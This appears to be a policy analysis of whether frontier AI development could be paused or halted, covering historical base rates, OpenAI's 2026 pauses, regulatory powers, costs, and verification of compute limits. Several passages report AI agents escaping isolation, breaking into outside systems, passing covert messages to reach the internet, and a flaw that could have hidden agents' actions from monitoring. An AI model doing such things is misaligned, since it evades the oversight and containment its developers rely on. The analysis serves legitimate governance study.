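Suppose, to take invented numbers, that over a century people had strong reasons to pursue 10,000 technologies and held back from 100 of them. A diligent researcher could publish a list of all 100, every entry correct, and readers would find it impressive. The rate of restraint would still be only

100 / 10,000 = 1 percent

Maas argues that any such list is probably too short, because many abandoned ideas left no public record. The rate would be 3 percent if the real number were 300, and 0.5 percent if half of the original 100 turned out to be bad business or brief delays. Either way, someone who knew nothing else about a new technology should expect people to pursue it.

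But people who want to slow AI do know something else about it, which is that many experts consider it dangerous. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 technologies looked seriously dangerous at the time, and that 60 of the 100 cases of restraint were among them. The rate for dangerous technologies would then be

60 / 200 = 30 percent

The list of 100 fits either rate. To tell which one applies, a researcher would also have to find the 140 dangerous technologies that people pursued anyway, and none of the lists includes them. They would be hard to find, because a technology's reputation for danger often comes from the campaign against it. A fair count would have to start from warnings that people gave before anyone knew the outcome.

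In narrower fields, researchers can sometimes count both the projects that were cancelled and those that continued. McNicol and colleagues did this for American weapons programmes, so they could report a cancellation rate. Harrison mentions research that found 61 automated decision systems, used for tasks such as detecting fraud, that Western governments cancelled between 2011 and 2020, but without the number that stayed in use, the cancellation rate is unknown.

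Choosing cases by their outcome also makes it hard to learn why people held back. Harrison looked for restrained technologies where protest might have helped, and set aside others, including the American supersonic airliner, where protest seemed less important. This is a reasonable way to learn what a successful protest looks like, but it can't show how often protests succeed because it leaves out the ones that failed.

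### The opposing reading

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, draws nearly the opposite lesson from history in *The Coming Wave*. As Harrison summarises it, the book groups AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which spread through the whole economy and make other inventions possible, and argues that for these "proliferation is the default." The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China refused British manufactures. All three eventually had to adopt what they had resisted. Suleyman treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception because they are extremely hard to build.

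Harrison replies that a technology can spread in the long run and still be restrained in the short run, and that 300 years is a long time. This reply supports a pause well, but it is weaker support for a permanent ban because it concedes much of Suleyman's point. Japan's delay also had a drawback, since the country eventually had to deal with foreigners who had not held back.

Harrison also rejects the comparison with electricity and the printing press. Individual inventors developed many of the earlier general-purpose technologies, whereas a handful of very large companies build frontier AI, amid rivalry between the United States and China. This difference doesn't clearly favour restraint, because a few companies are easier to find than scattered inventors but have much more money to resist restrictions.

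Suleyman's examples have the same weakness as the lists. The printing press is famous because it spread, so a history of famous technologies will contain few that people gave up. Grace gives an example of a valuable technology that people were slow to develop even though nobody was trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, when bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

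## Who could stop frontier AI work, and what it would cost them

An open letter in 2023 called on every AI developer to pause, and no leading developer did. In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, twice paused some training of its most capable models and later resumed. Nobody outside the company ordered either pause, and few outsiders had the power to do so.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months while developers and outside experts wrote shared safety rules. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur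 Elon Musk.

No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, the same year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-4's successor, but he criticised the letter and did not promise to wait.

The biologists' letter of 1974 was more successful, partly because its signatories included the leading users of the technique. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter, so most of its signatories were asking other people to stop. The biologists also asked for a halt to only two kinds of experiment, whereas the 2023 signatories asked companies to suspend the work their future products depended on.

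### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause followed a July 2026 test of hacking ability, in which OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Agents that should have had no contact with each other left messages in a service for fetching software components and used it to reach the internet.

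On 7 August, OpenAI decided that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the break-in and the evidence about Astra as the reasons for slowing down. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned such run was still on hold, and many jobs involving Astra were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. Smaller training runs continued.

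OpenAI also tightened its monitoring. Automated detectors now check a model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to more powerful checkers, with the aim of alerting staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. The system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it monitors, and OpenAI has said it won't bill customers for the extra computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

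A smaller breach led to the second pause. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, 日本時事新聞 reported. The company then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had to confirm that the gap was closed and test the system further before resuming.

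OpenAI dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October, but the wider halt seems to have started several days after the breach. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision hours after the company disclosed other incidents on Friday 25 September. If that is right, most of the affected work stopped for about a week.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also blocked internet access at two independent layers. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had a central control that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also required a safety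 review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before public release.

The September pause had a clear condition and ended when OpenAI judged that it had met that condition. Outsiders could check only some of the company's defences. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

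Each pause applied to one company, so coverage was much narrower than in 1974. Four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Who can order a halt

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. A 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Delaware's attorney general also lets the committee block a model's release.

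A board may find such powers hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within five days Altman was returning and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. A board that ordered a long halt could face similar resistance from staff and investors, although the OpenAI dispute was not about halting a project.

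Employees can also push for a halt. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August 2026, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have gone without the pause. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at both companies were debating whether to train new models at all. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Like the biologists in 1974, these employees have professional standing but no power to give orders. Their advantage over the biologists is that their employers would struggle to replace them.

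Governments have less direct power over training than over finished models, as the table shows.

| Who | Can they order training to stop? | What else can they do? |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Yes, at their own company | Delay or withdraw models |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | Oversees the leaders' decisions | Block a release |
| Investors | No | Refuse new money; vote on directors |
| US federal agencies | No general power | Restrict foreign access; review models voluntarily submitted |
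| California, New York and Illinois | No | Require disclosure; Illinois adds audits |
| European Commission | Not outside the European market | Restrict or withdraw models sold in Europe; impose fines |
| US Congress | Only by passing a new law | Hold hearings; require disclosure |

The state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Illinois' SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028,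 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could reveal a good reason to stop, but the developer would still decide whether to do so.

The EU AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. Losing European customers would be expensive, but a company could accept the loss and keep training models in the United States.

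The US Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic restricted access to two finished models but did not restrict training. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," Condon reported. Some proposals in Congress would give the government stronger powers. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. A draft that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

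In 1971, Congress could halt the supersonic airliner with much less agreement than it would need to halt frontier AI. The airliner needed new money from both chambers, so either one could stop it by refusing. AI companies don't need an annual appropriation, so stopping them would require both chambers to pass a law and the president to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

### What stopping would cost

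By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The count covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. The government had spent nearly a billion dollars on the SST when Congress stopped it, which is far less even after adjusting for inflation.

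A project is usually easier to stop when a lot of money remains to be spent on it, because the funder can save that money. Much of the spending on AI may be harder to save, because a company that has signed a long lease owes the rent whether or not it trains another model. A halt would save only the spending the company can still avoid.

Suppose a company plans to spend $100 billion on computers for a new generation of models, which would bring it $50 billion more than its existing models. (Both numbers are invented.) Before it signs any contracts, it should stop:

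50 < 100

After it has signed binding contracts for $70 billion, only $30 billion is avoidable, and it should continue:

50 > 30

The project is no better than before, but the company has given up most of what it would have saved by stopping. Britain's treaty with France similarly reduced what Britain would have saved by cancelling Concorde.

A halt that applied only to training new models would cost less than this. The same computers also run models for customers, and a company with spare capacity could rent it out. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. Most of that income could continue through a short pause, whereas an unfinished airliner earns nothing. A long halt would be harder to bear, because investors have paid for growth that depends on better models.

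OpenAI said its August changes had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research," but gave no figure. The company later said that its decision to pause training and evaluation had also put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Anthropic told Mills that it, too, had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Companies will evidently accept some delays for safety, but these examples do not show whether they would give up a product.

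A halt in frontier AI would also have to survive strong private demand for the technology, which none of the twelve older halts did.

### Could investors do what Congress did?

Investors have some power over developers, who rely on outside capital. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in August, and Anthropic has since done so. If investors stopped buying shares and lenders stopped making loans, neither company could keep expanding at its present pace.

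But investors decide separately, so if one fund refuses to invest because it thinks the work is dangerous, another can buy the shares, perhaps at a lower price. The government paid most of the SST's development costs, and no other backer replaced that money when Congress refused to continue funding it. Cutting off AI funding in the same way would require thousands of investors to reach the same view at about the same time, and they are much more likely to agree that AI is unprofitable than that it is unsafe.

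The refusal would also affect developers unequally. Google can pay for AI work partly from its advertising business, so it could continue after a smaller rival ran out of money. But the building boom has pushed both Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, into negative free cash flow, which means they are spending more cash than their businesses bring in and must draw on savings or raise money to keep doing so.

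A fall in the market could therefore slow frontier AI without anyone intending a halt. McNicol and colleagues found that American weapons programmes were cancelled far more often when defence budgets were falling. But a market fall would be a poor safety measure, because companies short of money would cut whatever seemed least profitable, which might include monitoring that adds 20 percent to computing costs. They could also restart the riskiest work as soon as investors returned.

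Public shareholders could increase the pressure to continue. Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of the companies' safety efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify that models behaved as intended. Anthropic said in November that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us." Its new shareholders may be less willing than its founders to accept those losses, though an accident that destroyed customers' trust would cost them money too.

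### Safety frameworks as stopping conditions

Most leading developers have published rules for handling dangerous models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found in 2025 that nine companies had set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. A threshold is a preset stopping condition if the company must halt work when it can't meet the precautions. OpenAI's framework comes close to setting such a condition. If a model reaches the Critical level during development, the company must "sufficiently minimize" the risks of developing it, even if it doesn't plan to release it.

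The handling of Astra is the best evidence that such rules can have an effect. OpenAI defined the threshold before any of its models came near it, and slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. President Kennedy also set conditions for stopping the supersonic airliner, but the FAA continued the project despite several unfavourable findings.

In *Path to Astra* on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. It responded with stronger safeguards and has since released models under the Astra name. The rules allow work to continue once the company considers the risk small enough. Even the highest threshold therefore leads to a delay rather than a halt if the company believes it can build adequate safeguards.

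A capability threshold also can't stop a project in time if the tests miss a dangerous ability, or if a less capable model does serious harm because its safeguards are weak. The research model that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, had not triggered OpenAI's Critical threshold, since Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after staff accidentally gave them internet access.

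The companies also judge their own compliance and can change the rules, so their commitments are weakest when keeping them would be most expensive. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework when it announced the August pause. The 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did.

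State law could make the frameworks harder to ignore. SB 53 requires companies to comply with what they publish and to explain any important change within 30 days, but they can still publish weaker rules. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements and keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that go beyond them. Regulators may therefore find the stricter promises harder to enforce.

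A more demanding approach would require developers to justify continuing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its "aspirational north star" is a full safety case, which sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough, as in aviation and nuclear power. The September pause shows why the method is promising. OpenAI had written down its assumption that the model could not reach the live internet, so when that assumption failed, staff had a specific reason to stop.

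OpenAI proposed in November that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing agreed capability limits, but it did not specify the first limit or how a developer would pass the check. Someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. If developers judge it themselves, they will probably stop for faults they expect to fix in weeks. They would find it much harder to decide to abandon a model, because they would be giving up the product their company was built to sell.

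## Whether rivalry would undo a halt in frontier AI

OpenAI said its autumn pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, although it lasted less than two weeks. A longer halt would face more of this pressure, from other companies and from other countries. The argument that rivalry would undo it has four premises:

1. Rivals are close enough to take the lead if the leader stops.
2. The prize is large enough to make them want to.
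3. Nobody outside can see whether a developer has really stopped.
4. A developer that wants to resume can do so at once.

If all four are true, a government that halts its own industry will probably lose the lead, and one that signs an agreement has reason to cheat and to expect others to cheat. The nuclear test moratorium collapsed under similar conditions. The American renunciation of biological weapons survived Soviet cheating, but the United States had little use for those weapons.

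### How far behind the followers are

Analysts often measure the gap by comparing closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model had first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

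Other measures give longer gaps. On an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. The secret tests are probably fairer, because developers can train a model on public questions, even by accident.

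The gap in hardware is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that its working chips match about 81,000 (plausibly between 36,000 and 141,000) of Nvidia's H100s, a common yardstick for AI chips. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. American export controls hold back Huawei's chips, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect the company to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

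Comparing two sites may exaggerate the difference between the countries. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in China, against 56 in the United States by the end of 2026, which puts China at about 43 percent of the American total. But the count measures electrical capacity and includes data centres that do no AI work, and Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) points out that China is building power plants rapidly, which could narrow the gap.

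The gap in models is smaller than the gap in hardware partly because test scores measure a developer's best model, and training one good model takes only a small part of a country's chips. The total stock of chips limits how many experiments developers can run, how many customers they can serve and how many copies of a model they can deploy. Followers also have an easier job because the leader has already shown what is possible and better methods keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year while the United States kept far more and better chips.

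Nobody can calculate the real gap between rivals from public scores, because companies may have unreleased models. Raschka warns that companies may have reached a given score with a private model before any public model did, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have stronger models than they sell. If a company finished its best model five months before releasing it, a rival three months behind the public version would be eight months behind the company's best model, unless the rival had unreleased models too.

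If American developers stopped and their followers kept up their recent pace, the best Chinese open-weight model would match today's leading public model in about three months. Going further would be harder, because the followers would have to find new methods themselves, with fewer chips. The first premise is therefore well supported if one country halts for a year or more, but less so if it pauses for a few weeks. An American company that stopped alone would be in a worse position, since export controls do not slow its American rivals.

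### A product with a billion users

Frontier AI already has more than a billion users, whereas the nuclear ramjet had no customer and the supersonic airliner had no passengers when Congress stopped it. In China, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. A halt would therefore require both governments to hold back an industry that many of their citizens use and many companies expect to profit from.

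Ballistic missiles removed the demand for several of the halted weapons. For frontier AI, the most likely substitute for a new model is an old one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers a halt in which companies would stop trying to make AI more capable but could keep selling the models they already had. In the formula used for Pluto, S would then be large, because customers would lose only the next model's improvements, and someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters might hardly notice the loss.

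Old models would do little to satisfy a government that wants better AI than its rival has. A weapon that is good enough can end the search for a better one, as the Polaris and Minuteman missiles did, but only if leaders believe it will stay good enough whatever the other side builds. Few people could be confident of that with today's models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, although this also makes such uses harder to restrict.

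The second premise is the best supported of the four, at least while the people in charge expect to control what they build.

### What outsiders could see

Most proposals for verifying a halt focus on chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them in buildings that use a lot of electricity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily stop all training above a set amount of computing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that such a limit is a stand-in for banning dangerous development directly. They would prefer a direct ban, but think people understand the dangers too poorly to write one.

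In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and divided the work into three tasks. Inspectors would have to watch known data centres, track newly made chips and find any hidden ones.

At a known data centre, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all advanced chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns, and three companies supply the fast memory.

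Hidden chips are the hardest part of verifying a halt. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government was trying to hide it. 100,000 chips is somewhat more than the estimate for Huawei's site.

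How much a hidden site could do depends on the limit it was evading. Four of the eight proposals set a total number of computing operations above which training would be illegal, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40 percent of that in practice. A site with 10,000 of them would then manage

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

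The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit.

| Limit (operations) | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 290 days |

A strict limit on the computing used to train models would be easy to break in secret, while a looser one would be much harder to break but would let developers legally train larger models. Governments would also have to keep lowering the limit, because less computing is needed to produce a dangerous model as methods improve.

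Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study using public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also note that they did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what either would do after catching the other in a violation.

Research is harder to police than training. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips. It would also need skilled people. Scher roughly estimates that only tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI,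 few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and for governments to offer whistleblowers rewards and asylum.

That advantage may not last, because AI systems are taking over more of the research. A secret project that relied on them would need chips but hardly any staff who might report it. Scher lists 28 possible methods of checking but concludes, "we remain uncertain about how easy it will be" for countries to verify research limits.

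The third premise is too strong as stated. Outsiders can already see the largest data centres, and inspectors inside them could probably tell whether a huge training run was under way. Outsiders could not detect small experiments or be sure of finding a well-hidden site. An agreement modelled on the 1963 test ban would cover only the largest training runs, which outsiders can detect. It would leave research legal, and that research would gradually make smaller runs more powerful.

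### How quickly work could resume

A halt in training would leave the weights, code and chips intact, so developers could resume quickly if the halt were short. After a halt of several years, they would have to replace staff and funding. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, the effort spent on it would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

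The restart formula counted only losses (L) and left out what would improve during a halt. If chip factories kept working and the world's AI computing power doubled every year, there would be four times as much of it after two years, and a training run that once occupied a developer's whole share for four months would take one month. The savings could outweigh the losses, making it cheaper to resume than it had been to continue. Scher argues that a lasting halt would therefore have to restrict computing power, data and algorithms together, since progress in one could cancel out limits on another.

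The fourth premise is therefore largely right about a halt that covers only training, but it is less clear that this makes a halt more likely to fail. A government that knows it can restart quickly risks less by agreeing to stop, and has less to fear from cheating if it finds out in time. Unlike the American nuclear testers of 1961, an AI developer with its staff and data centres in place could respond to a breach within weeks, though a rival might take that readiness as a sign of bad faith.

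Governments could also deliberately make restarting slower. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include gathering chips into monitored sites, capping chip production and fitting chips with remote off-switches. These measures would make a halt more durable, but they would be harder to agree on because each side would give up the ability to restart quickly if the other did.

### A danger that rivals share

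Supporters of an international halt doubt that winning the race would benefit any country. Scher describes catastrophic risks from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), including human extinction. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to prevent "uncontrollably powerful AI." If they are right about the danger, a country that wins the race could destroy itself along with its rival, so both have the same reason to stop.

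The argument depends on how likely disaster is. Let G be what a country would gain by continuing alone, D what it would lose in a disaster, and p the chance of one. If its rival has stopped, continuing is worthwhile only if

(1 − p)G > pD

If D is nine times G, continuing makes sense only if p is below 10 percent. A government that put p at 20 percent would stay stopped even if it were certain it could cheat without being caught, because its own project would be the main threat to it.

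If the rival is still working, stopping would give up the gain without removing the danger. Each government would have to believe that the other had stopped and that it took the risk equally seriously. Inspections could help show that the other had stopped, but not much about how seriously it took the risk.

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments began to treat AI as a shared risk. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the Chinese government calls the same talks an AI dialogue. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should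 always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

None of this commits either country to slow down, as ChinaTechNews noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Both governments evidently want to avoid accidents and misunderstandings, but neither acts as if it thinks p is too high for winning to be worthwhile. A serious accident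 could change that, as could better evidence about whether developers can control their strongest models.

Supporters of a halt can also point out that governments have overestimated a rival's progress before, as the Americans did with the Soviet nuclear-powered bomber. Estimates of Chinese AI leave room for similar mistakes. Everlyn and colleagues found that published figures for China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, so people who want to raise the alarm and people who want to dismiss it can both easily find a number to quote. But governments can also underestimate a rival. For years, Western governments did not know how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was.

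Today's analysts have some advantages over those of 1958. Cottier and Bye could count the cooling towers on Huawei's buildings in commercial satellite photographs, and anyone can download Kimi and test it. Analysts mainly lack information about unreleased models. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If they also exchanged some of the results, each would know better how close the other was.
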